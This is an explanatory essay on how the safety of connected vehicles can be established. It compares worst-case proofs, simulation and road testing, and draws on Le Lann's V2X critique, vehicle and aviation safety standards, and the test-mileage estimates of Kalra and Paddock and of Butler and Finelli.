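# Worst-case proof, simulation and testing in the safety engineering of connected vehicles

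## Life-critical systems, connected vehicles and the case for proof

A connected vehicle is a car, truck or bus that exchanges radio messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a network. Its makers hope that these messages will prevent crashes, and anyone assessing whether they will must decide what evidence to require. Some engineers want a mathematical proof that the vehicle stays safe in the worst conditions it can meet, while others think that simulations and road tests can provide most of the evidence.

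Two cars travelling one behind the other on a motorway at 100 km/h illustrate the argument. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car has to stop without hitting it. The rear car has a radar that measures the gap and a radio that can receive a braking message from the front car. The message may arrive at once, late or never. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap needed depends on how long the rear car takes to start braking. At this speed, each tenth of a second of delay uses up 2.8 m, so a rear car that starts braking half a second after the front car needs a gap of about 14 m.

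The two cars are cyberphysical systems, meaning that computers and networks control their physical machinery. Braking is a life-critical function because its failure can kill or severely injure people. The worst case is the least favourable combination of circumstances that the engineer's stated assumptions allow. Here, it might be strong brakes on the front car, weak brakes on the rear car, a slow radar reading and a lost message. A worst-case bound is a limit on a delay, a distance or a number of failures that holds in every combination the assumptions allow, but is not guaranteed outside them. For example, a bound that assumes at most one lost message does not apply if three are lost in a row.

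The French computer scientist Gérard Le Lann (2015), in *Some Open Safety Issues in Vehicular Networks*, considered a worse version, in which the front car brakes just as the rear car's radar fails. A second radar might not help, since whatever disabled one could disable both. Le Lann's remedy is a backup that works on a different principle, and radio is an obvious candidate. The gaps can also be small. In an example from Le Lann (2012), *Integrated Safety and Efficiency in Intelligent Vehicular Networks*, the cars are 3 m apart at 120 km/h. If the front car slows at 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps its speed, the gap closes in less than 0.9 seconds.

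### Four kinds of evidence

An engineer can use a proof to support the claim that the rear car will always stop in time. A proof is a deduction, made by hand or checked by computer, that a property holds in every case a model allows. The model might describe each car by its position, speed and braking limits, and set a maximum delay for the rear car. From these the engineer derives a gap that is always sufficient. The proof covers infinitely many cases, but only within the model, so it does not by itself show that a real car will stop in time.

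Simulation also uses a model, but runs it on chosen or sampled cases. In *Cooperative Driving* (2022), Lo Cigno and Segata simulated much the same emergency with a line of eight vehicles at 100 km/h. The leader braked at 8 m/s² to a standstill, and no follower could brake harder than 9 m/s². With adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead using only sensors, and a time gap of half a second, the second and third followers hit the vehicles ahead of them. With the same time gap and a controller that received the preceding vehicle's driving commands by radio, all the vehicles stopped with 2 m to spare. Adaptive cruise control also avoided collisions when the time gap was one second.

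One crash is enough to refute the claim that sensor-only control is safe at half a second, at least in that model. The successful stops are weaker evidence because they cover one speed and one braking rate, so they reveal little about other roads or brakes.

Testing means running the real system, or part of it, on chosen cases or in ordinary use. Because the tyres, brakes and radios are real, the results include effects that a modeller may have left out, but they cover only what happened in those runs. In a controlled experiment, the same cars perform the same manoeuvre with the radio on and with it off, while the experimenter keeps everything else as steady as possible. If the stopping distances differ, the radio is the likely reason. This shows whether the radio helps in those conditions, but not whether the car is safe.

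These kinds of evidence overlap in practice. Lo Cigno and Segata changed the controller and kept the emergency the same, as in a controlled experiment, but they did this in a simulation, so their comparison is subject to the simulation's limits.

### Two meanings of safety

Le Lann (2019) points out in *Cyberphysical Constructs and Concepts for Fully Automated Networked Vehicles* that engineers and computer scientists do not always mean the same thing by "safety". In critical physical systems it means that there are no catastrophes, while in computer science it means that a program never violates a predicate, a condition on the program's state that must stay true. For example, a braking controller that never commands anything obeys the rule that it must never command the brakes and the accelerator together. It is easy to prove this controller safe in the computer science sense, but the car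 would fail to brake and would hit the one in front.

Computer scientists pair safety with a second property, liveness, which requires that something useful eventually happens. A program that applies the brakes after ten seconds satisfies liveness, even if that is too late for the rear car. Le Lann concludes that proofs of logical safety and liveness are necessary but not sufficient, because the physical world adds distances and deadlines. Readers of a paper that calls a vehicle protocol "provably safe" therefore need to check which kind of safety the proof covers.

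Physical safety is easy to achieve if vehicles drive slowly and keep enormous gaps. Le Lann grants that safety is then trivial to demonstrate, and so also asks for efficiency, meaning the smallest safe gaps at the highest speeds. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from that second demand.

Le Lann also uses the word "safety" somewhat loosely. *Autonomic Vehicular Networks* (Le Lann, 2018) defines it as a significant reduction in severe injuries, deaths and damage. The 2019 report's goal is crash ratios well below those of human driving, with deaths and severe injuries ideally eliminated. Both are statements about rates, which one can check by counting, given enough driving. "No catastrophe in any case the assumptions allow" is different, because counting can refute it but cannot establish it. How much proof to demand depends partly on which kind of statement a regulator or buyer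 wants, even before anyone sets a numerical target.

### What V2X radio adds

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication covers radio messages between vehicles, roadside units, pedestrians and networks. Hasan, Mohan and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms*, describe vehicles that exchange information at any time, from any place, to any network. The relevant part for the two cars on the motorway is the beacon, a short status message that each vehicle broadcasts one to ten times a second. Europe's version is the Cooperative Awareness Message, and its counterpart is the Basic Safety Message. Both carry basic status and position, according to *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception*, which also describes work on messages that let vehicles share what their sensors detect. Volkswagen's connected cars already send beacons in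 Europe, and Bauder (2023) studied them in *CAM' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes*.

The current European specification is *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Each beacon contains the time, the vehicle's position and motion, which of its systems are active, and details such as its dimensions and type. A vehicle must send beacons between 100 and 1,000 ms apart. Within those limits, it sends a new beacon when, since the last one, its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 m, or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s.

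A car braking hard, at 8 m/s², meets the speed condition in about 60 ms, when it has lost 0.5 m/s. Its next beacon is therefore due as soon as the minimum interval has passed. On a congested channel, however, ETSI allows that minimum to rise to one second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m. Receivers are not allowed to forward beacons, so vehicles outside the sender's direct range do not get them.

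These rules govern when a vehicle generates a beacon, but when the beacon arrives depends partly on the channel access protocol, which sets when each radio may transmit. Some beacons may never arrive. Le Lann warned in 2015 that radio links can stay garbled for more than 300 ms, and that without acknowledgements nobody notices a failed delivery.

Two families of radio can carry the messages. One derives from Wi-Fi and uses the IEEE 802.11p standard, on which Europe's ITS-G5 is closely modelled. Its backers include the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, which vehicle manufacturers founded in 2002. The consortium's declared goal, in *Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving (CCAD)* (2023), is better road safety and traffic efficiency. The other family, promoted by the 5G Automotive Association, comes from mobile telephony, first LTE and then 5G. Cellular radios can communicate through the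 telephone network or over a direct link called a sidelink. In 2019 Le Lann described the car industry as divided between the two families, with some companies supporting both.

Lo Cigno and Segata do not recommend one family of radio technology over the other. They argue that any single radio technology is a single point of failure, because an interface can break and an attacker can jam the channel. Using both families would reduce the problem but not solve it, since both can be jammed.

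How much depends on a beacon varies with what the receiving car does with it. The least demanding use is to warn the driver. In ETSI's example, the receiver compares the sender's state with its own, estimates the risk of a collision and may inform the driver. If the beacon never arrives, the driver can still see the road and the car still has its radar, so they are roughly as safe as they would have been without V2X, unless the driver has come to rely on the warnings. A warning also depends on the driver reacting in time. *Safe Automated Driving on Highways* (Le Lann, 2017) cites studies in which distracted drivers needed 5 to 8 seconds to take over from an automated system, where 1 to 2 seconds would have been acceptable.

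Cooperative adaptive cruise control feeds radio data directly into the program that accelerates and brakes the car. It is usually used in a platoon, a line of vehicles following one another closely in one lane under automatic control. One of the controllers in Lo Cigno and Segata's simulation held a constant gap of 5 m at 100 km/h. An engineer who chooses that gap is relying on the messages to arrive. Le Lann complained that analyses of such controllers ignored waiting times on the channel and, with some notable exceptions, mostly ignored lost messages.

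Radio also lets vehicles agree on a lane change before any of them moves, which sensors cannot do well. A radar detects a hazard once it has begun to develop, and the car can then only react. Le Lann calls this reactive safety and the advance agreement proactive safety, and wants both.

The agreement has to arrive in time. The 2017 paper dismisses the target of delivering emergency messages within 100 ms as meaningless, because the target does not specify whether it holds when messages are lost, and because the distance a car covers in 100 ms depends on its speed. That judgment seems a little harsh, since the target is a start, but a worst-case bound does have to state those missing conditions.

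A message is life-critical in this sense only if it has to prevent a collision. Le Lann classes a warning of an accident 300 m ahead as non-critical for a car travelling at 108 km/h, which has ten seconds to decide what to do.

### Le Lann's thesis

Le Lann is an emeritus research director at Inria, the French national institute for research in computing. AIN7's *Bref CV* (2024) describes a career mainly in computer networks and systems that must not fail. In the 1970s Vint Cerf invited Le Lann to Stanford to help build a method of error and flow control into TCP/IP, the protocol on which the internet runs. Le Lann later worked on deterministic versions of Ethernet for real-time networks, one of which the French Navy made a standard for its suppliers. IT History Society's *Gerard Le Lann* (2015) also lists proof-based system engineering among Le Lann's main research areas and notes that the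 French Academy of Sciences gave Le Lann the Willis Lamb Award in 2012. Le Lann is a critic with a stake in the outcome, because the vehicle research has a North American industrial partner and has produced a rival design.

In the 2019 report, Le Lann writes, "Proofs of properties for worst-case conditions are mandatory in life/safety critical systems." Le Lann takes the principle from fields such as nuclear power, air transport and crewed space missions, and argues that networked automated vehicles belong in the same category. Designers must state which failures and attacks they assume, how often these can occur at worst, and how heavily the vehicles load the radio channel. They must then prove that the vehicles respond in time under those conditions.

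Le Lann argues that simulations, tests and experiments cannot replace proofs, because statistical methods do not reveal worst cases. Simulation can provide average delays, losses and crashes for conditions short of the worst, but even those averages can be trusted only if someone has shown that the model matches the real system. Le Lann has the same reservation about tests and experiments, but still sees a use for all three after the overall design has been validated.

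According to Le Lann, the sensing and control methods that vehicles take from robotics are backed by proofs and quantified results, while V2X designs have no proofs. They lack bounded communication delays, demonstrated reliability at realistic rates of message loss, and a way for vehicles to reach explicit agreements. Their designers also haven't quantified the deaths and injuries that V2X would prevent. Le Lann adds that V2X can make a car less safe than it would be with only its own sensors, because it exposes the car to cyberattack. Lo Cigno and Segata hold almost the opposite view, that communication is essential for some functions, useful for others and "never detrimental".

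The criticism has become stronger over time. A table in Le Lann's 2012 paper listed proofs for platoons, for example about their motion, and "simulations, few proofs" for vehicle radio networks. The table had a question mark for both on safety when components fail.

Le Lann's alternative is the cohort, a platoon with ranked members, a specified size limit and a rule for splitting when a link fails. The 2019 report claims that cohorts offer "theoretical absolute safety", meaning no deaths or severe injuries in rear-end collisions. It also sets requirements for anything designers add to a car's own sensors and control, and these could reasonably be applied to cohorts too. Designers must give formulas for the longest time vehicles need to coordinate when the channel is busiest and failures are at their highest. They must also show how far the addition reduces deaths, severe injuries and gaps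 between vehicles, under clearly stated assumptions, and that attackers and eavesdroppers cannot compromise safety or privacy.

Whoever has to judge the thesis faces three questions:

- Is worst-case proof required? Le Lann argues from other dangerous industries, where it is established practice. But roads already operate with a level of harm, about nine deaths a day in France by the report's own figure, and a large reduction in that number would satisfy the report's definition of safety.
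- Can other evidence replace it? Lo Cigno and Segata are no less strict about the stakes, and call a decision system that is right 99.999% of the time useless if its one error kills. Yet they judge a radio network by whether the application gets what it needs, which is something one can simulate and measure. A proof, for its part, is only as good as its assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption made in the design holds in operation.
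- Is the comparison with robotics fair? The same 2019 report criticises robotics designs in which each car silently guesses what the others will do, and calls the analysis needed to prove them safe unrealistic. Its complaint about one well-known formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is that the model serves to settle who is to blame for an accident. Worst-case safety is not too hard to demonstrate, Le Lann writes, when distances are large enough and there are no failures or cyberattacks. If the robotics proofs depend on conditions like those, V2X designers could fairly ask to be judged under the same ones.

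## Setting the safety requirement

Before anyone can prove or test that a car is safe, someone must write down what "safe" means for that car. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later. Le Lann cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argues that a wrong requirement leads to failure even if programmers implement it correctly and verify the software formally.

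Safety engineers usually start by naming the hazard. They rate how severe it is and how often people face it, then choose a tolerable failure rate. They turn that rate into properties a designer can check, such as a deadline for a message, a minimum gap, or the number of faults the system must survive.

### Naming and rating the hazard

For the two cars on the motorway, the hazard is that the rear car starts braking too late to stop behind the front car. Radio failure is only one possible cause. An engineer who writes down only "the radio fails" as the hazard will not look for cases where the rear car starts braking too late while the radio is working.

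Car makers rate hazards with ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its second edition dates from 2018. Engineers give each hazard three scores:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for situations that drivers meet on almost every trip or that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
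- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. ISO provides a table for this, which is equivalent to adding up the scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

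Late braking in a platoon with 5 m gaps would score S3 and C3, because hardly any driver could react in time. The exposure score is more debatable. An engineer who defines the situation as "driving in a platoon on a motorway" would choose E4 and arrive at ASIL D. Another might define it as "the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can", which may happen only a few times a year, and so choose E2 and arrive at ASIL B. ISO warns engineers not to define situations so narrowly that the level drops, but they still have to judge how narrow is too narrow.

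The level also depends on what the radio is used for. If it only warns a driver who is keeping a normal distance, most drivers can still brake by sight, which lowers the controllability score and therefore the level.

### Choosing a tolerable failure rate

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for airliners, sorts failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less.

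British regulators arrived at this number while certifying Concorde. In the 1960s they put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That suggested a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all such causes combined. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The resulting limit of one per billion flight hours therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and keeps them because the aircraft built to them have been acceptably safe.

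The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Since September 2024, the binding rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has also required manufacturers to limit catastrophic pairs of failures in which one of the two can stay hidden for more than one flight.

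That last rule would suit the two cars well. Suppose the rear car's radio fails unnoticed, and weeks later its radar fails just as the front car brakes. One way to satisfy the FAA is to multiply the rate of the hidden failure by the time it can go unnoticed, and keep the result at or below 1 in 1,000. A radio that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. The radar could fail about once in a million hours, giving a combined failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

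Outside aviation, the general standard is IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electronic safety systems in factories, power stations and elsewhere. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A summary of the standard by PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists these ranges. ISO 26262 also has hourly targets, but they cover only random hardware failures.

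| Level | Target per hour | What the target applies to |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, catastrophic | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | one failure condition |
| FAA, hazardous | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | one failure condition |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one safety function |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one safety function |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one safety function |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one safety function |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | random hardware failures, one safety goal |
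| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | random hardware failures, one safety goal |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | random hardware failures, one safety goal |

For a function that rarely acts, IEC counts failures per demand, meaning per occasion when the function is needed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of the software-based system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, for which the requirement was one failure in 1,000 demands. That requirement is modest compared with those for aircraft flight control, or with the 10⁻¹² failures per hour that Littlewood reports for some railway applications.

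Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to a safety function that software helps to carry out, but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves its share. IEC recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood think the demonstration should be routine, but know of very few cases in which anyone has made it adequately.

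It makes sense to ask how often a program fails, even though some engineers argue that software does not fail at random and so probabilities do not apply to it. Littlewood agrees that a faulty program will normally fail every time it meets the same input, but nobody knows when that input will next turn up in use.

Engineers often avoid estimating software reliability by assuming an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how this can lead them to improve the wrong component. In its example, software and a mechanical part with a failure rate of 10⁻² back each other up, while a third part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has no backup. If the software's rate is assumed to be 10⁻³¹, the third part looks like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the first two fail together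 at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of the third.

### How roads compare with aircraft

US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To compare this with aviation, one needs a rate per hour, and so an average speed. At 30 mph:

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times the aviation figure. The rate has risen since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported 40,901 deaths in 2023, or 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, and estimated a rate of 1.20 for 2024. The 2024 rate is equivalent to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the aviation figure.

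The ratio compares different things. The road figure includes every death, even those caused by drunk drivers, while the aviation figure is an upper limit on one kind of technical failure. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, their total is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the ratio falls to between three and four. The British regulators' estimate for severe accidents of all kinds, one per million hours, is higher than the road figure. This doesn't mean that a passenger was safer in a car, because a single air accident can kill hundreds of people. The hourly road figure also depends on the assumed speed, and would double at 60 mph.

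The acceptable failure rate also depends on the size of the fleet. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, or about 108 billion hours at 30 mph. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would happen about 108 times a year in that traffic. At the ASIL D hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, there would be about 1,080 failures a year for each safety goal, although not all would be fatal. The FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. A regulator who wanted to apply that standard to a popular car model would need a limit well below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

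One possible target is half the 2024 death rate, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour from all causes combined. Le Lann's "theoretical absolute safety" is far stricter.

### Hazards that need no fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an automated car can also cause a crash when every part works as designed. A radar program must discard echoes from bridges and road signs, so it may also ignore a stationary lorry. A working radio may lose messages because hundreds of other radios are transmitting.

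ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers gaps in the specification, limits in the performance of sensors and algorithms, and misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car gives warnings. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a limitation leads to harm. They try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones.

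ISO gives no failure rate for these hazards, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend an acceptance criterion, such as fewer crashes than human drivers have. For V2X, this criterion may matter more than the hardware targets. A radio could comfortably meet the ASIL D figure and still deliver too few messages, because a beacon lost on a crowded channel is not a hardware failure. Deliberate attacks such as jamming fall outside both standards and are covered by ISO/SAE 21434.

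### From a failure rate to a deadline

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour does not tell a radio engineer what to build. The following conversion uses invented but plausible numbers for the two cars. Suppose the tolerable rate for late braking is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the front car brakes hard once in every 100 hours of driving. Dividing the hazard rate by the demand rate, a method that appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, gives the failures allowed per emergency. Here that is one in a million. (IEC would classify this function by its hourly rate, because drivers need it more than once a year, but the division is still useful to the designer.)

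Suppose that the radar on its own responds too late in one emergency out of 1,000. The radio can then be allowed to respond too late once in 1,000 as well, as long as the two fail independently. This calculation is invalid if anything, such as a shared power supply, can disable both at once.

The next step is to set the message's deadline. With a 14 m gap at 100 km/h, the rear car has half a second to start braking after the front car does. If its computer and brakes need 0.2 seconds of that, the message must arrive within 0.3 seconds. If the front car sends its warning immediately and repeats it every 0.1 seconds, and each copy that gets through takes at most 0.05 seconds, three copies can arrive in time. The system must therefore work even if the first two are lost. With a 5 m gap, the rear car would have only 0.18 seconds, less than its computer and brakes need, so no radio could deliver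 the warning in time unless the front car sent it before starting to brake.

The engineer now has a distance, a deadline and a number of tolerated faults. If each of a message's three copies has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, all three are lost once in 1,000 emergencies, which is just good enough. But radio losses tend to come in bursts. A link that stays garbled for more than 300 ms, as Le Lann warned in 2015, would lose all three copies. The requirement therefore has to specify which patterns of loss the car must tolerate, not just an average loss rate.

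Average delays have the same weakness. A radio that delivers 999 of every 1,000 brake commands in 20 ms and the other in 600 ms has an average delay of just under 21 ms. A second radio that always takes 100 ms is almost five times slower on average, but it always meets the 300 ms deadline, which the first misses once in every 1,000 commands. The average may be a reasonable guide for a traffic map or a music stream, where an occasional late update does little harm, but a single late brake command can cause a crash. Late commands may also cluster at the worst moments, because when many cars brake at once, they all send messages at the same time.

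This is a good argument against averages, but it doesn't quite establish Le Lann's position. In the example, the radio could be late once in 1,000 emergencies because the radar was a backup. An engineer working from a tolerable failure rate only needs late messages to be rare enough, which is a weaker condition than an absolute limit on the delay. A rate of one in 1,000 is also easy enough to measure. Rarer failures take longer to test for, which makes a proven bound more attractive.

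### Do the standards require proof?

Le Lann calls worst-case proofs "mandatory". The standards are less strict, at least for software, where the usual term is "formal methods". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a specification devoted to formal methods, describes those in IEC 61508 as mathematical and logical techniques for specifying, designing and checking software.

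In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, IEC recommends formal proof of software at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. The SIL 4 advice is older than that edition, since an undated teaching slide, *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, gives it under the standard's earlier number, IEC 1508. A developer may omit a highly recommended technique but must record the reasons.

In the 2024 specification, IEC acknowledges that software can still fail while running even if its developers used the recommended methods, and adds that mathematical techniques can rule out many of these failures. It also notes that a proof may be possible in principle but too complex to write out in full and check reliably.

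Aviation standards permit proof but do not require it. Developers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. Under DO-333 they may replace some reviews and tests with a formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. They still have to run tests on the computer that will fly. The FAA accepts DO-178 and its supplements, partly because it may be impossible to test a complex system exhaustively.

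ISO gives formal verification the weakest endorsement. In ISO 26262, it recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B, and does not "highly recommend" it at any level.

Le Lann's "mandatory" is therefore wrong as a description of these standards. Le Lann could reply that the standards deal with proofs about programs, whereas the 2019 report is mainly about proofs for the whole system, such as a proof that the vehicles always agree on a manoeuvre in time. That distinction is fair, and the FAA comes close to Le Lann's position by banning single failures that cause a catastrophe. This is a worst-case requirement, and manufacturers have to show by analysis that they meet it. For combinations of failures, though, the FAA accepts a low enough probability together with engineering judgment.

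Proof can also make only a limited contribution to the numerical targets. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, favours rigorous mathematical development because it demonstrably eliminates whole classes of errors. The best results Ladkin knew of came from the company Praxis, which measured 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines in a helicopter landing system of 27,000 lines. Even this excellent record means about six defects. Ladkin concludes that no development method can support claims of one failure in a billion hours, and that engineers should give up such claims.

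### Le Lann's principles beside the standards

The 2019 report contains seven principles for automated vehicles:

- (a) Designers specify life-critical and non-critical functions separately and run them on physically separate equipment.
- (b) Critical equipment has backups of a different kind.
- (c) A vehicle does not rely on roadside units, cloud services or control centres. It may use satellite signals to find its position and the time.
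- (d) Design starts from the whole problem and does not depend on a particular communication technology.
- (e) Reliability figures hold even at the worst rates of failure and attack that the designers have stated.
- (f) Formulas give the longest response times under the heaviest stated load on the computers and the radio channel.
- (g) Designers prove safety for the worst cases, and report rates of harmful crashes together with the gaps between vehicles.

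Much of this would be familiar to an aircraft engineer. The FAA's list of fail-safe techniques includes redundancy and isolating systems from one another, and the FAA expects manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data. Principle (c) is stricter than airline practice, in which control centres follow the aircraft. Le Lann's model here is TCAS, the system through which aircraft on a collision course coordinate directly with each other. Le Lann rejects outside help because it may malfunction or be compromised. Satellite signals have the same weaknesses, so the exception for satellites is a little awkward.

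The main difference is that (f) and (g) require a technique that the standards only recommend or accept. Principle (g) also combines proof with crash rates. If a design provably never crashes under its assumptions, any crashes show how often those assumptions fail, so the crash rate is still worth reporting after a successful proof.

The failure rate that accompanies these strict principles is surprisingly loose. Le Lann writes that failures of safety functions must have a probability well below 10⁻ˣ per hour, with x greater than 3. An x of 9, which matches aviation, would satisfy this, but so would an x of 4, which falls short even of SIL 1. At the boundary, where x is 3, there is one failure in 1,000 hours, a million times the aviation rate. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would experience a failure about every three years.

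Le Lann then asks where the V2X literature shows that packet delivery ratios, the share of messages that arrive, meet this requirement. The question compares a figure per message with a requirement per hour. A car that sends ten beacons a second sends 36,000 an hour, so if every lost beacon counted as a failure, one failure in 1,000 hours would mean losing no more than one beacon in 36 million. But a car that can survive two losses in a row has not failed when it loses one. An engineer applying Le Lann's test to a radio first has to decide how many consecutive losses amount to a failure, and how often such a run would coincide with an emergency.

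## Estimating safety from road testing

The most direct way to find out whether a car meets a target failure rate is to drive it and count the failures, but rare failures take a long time to appear.

### How far to drive without a death

Suppose that a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. An engineer wants to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below p. The usual rule is that a car with a rate of p or higher should have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting through the test. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 1 − C gives the length of the test:

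n = −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance between fatal crashes at the claimed rate without having one. The 95% means that a car whose true rate is exactly the claimed rate would wrongly pass this test one time in 20. It is not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what else the engineer knows about it.

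In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. A single death during the test raises the distance for 95% confidence to about 435 million miles.

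That only shows that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than humans. Their answers, all at 95% confidence, are:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
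| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are calculated from the number of events needed. The relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving.

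For the last row, Kalra and Paddock required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. The distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Showing a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars. Showing that a car is far better than human drivers would take much less time.

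The death rate for human drivers also changes while the test is running. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure used here, and it has risen since 2013.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers met this problem earlier and in a worse form, because their targets are stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined it for NASA. They treat a program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and gives a right or wrong answer to each. If p is now the probability of a wrong answer per input and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

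P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

As in Littlewood's argument, the randomness lies in when the next troublesome input arrives, not in the program.

Butler and Finelli considered a program required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. At ten inputs a second, the program may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, 11,415 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000 copies. These figures understate the testing time needed, since a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

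There are far more cars than aircraft, which makes rare faults easier to detect. Americans drive 108 billion hours each year, or 10 billion hours about every five weeks. If every car had a feature with a fault that occurs on average once in 10 billion hours, the fault could show up quickly. But the feature would already be on sale by then, and the public would be the test subjects.

A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers fix the bugs that tests reveal, then predicts the failure rate of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. They would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd, because it would cause a failure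 only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps most with slow systems, so it would help less with a braking controller.

### Can several versions multiply the odds?

Engineers can also avoid the long test by building an ultra-reliable system out of moderately reliable parts. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers then only have to test that each version fails on no more than one input in a million, which is feasible.

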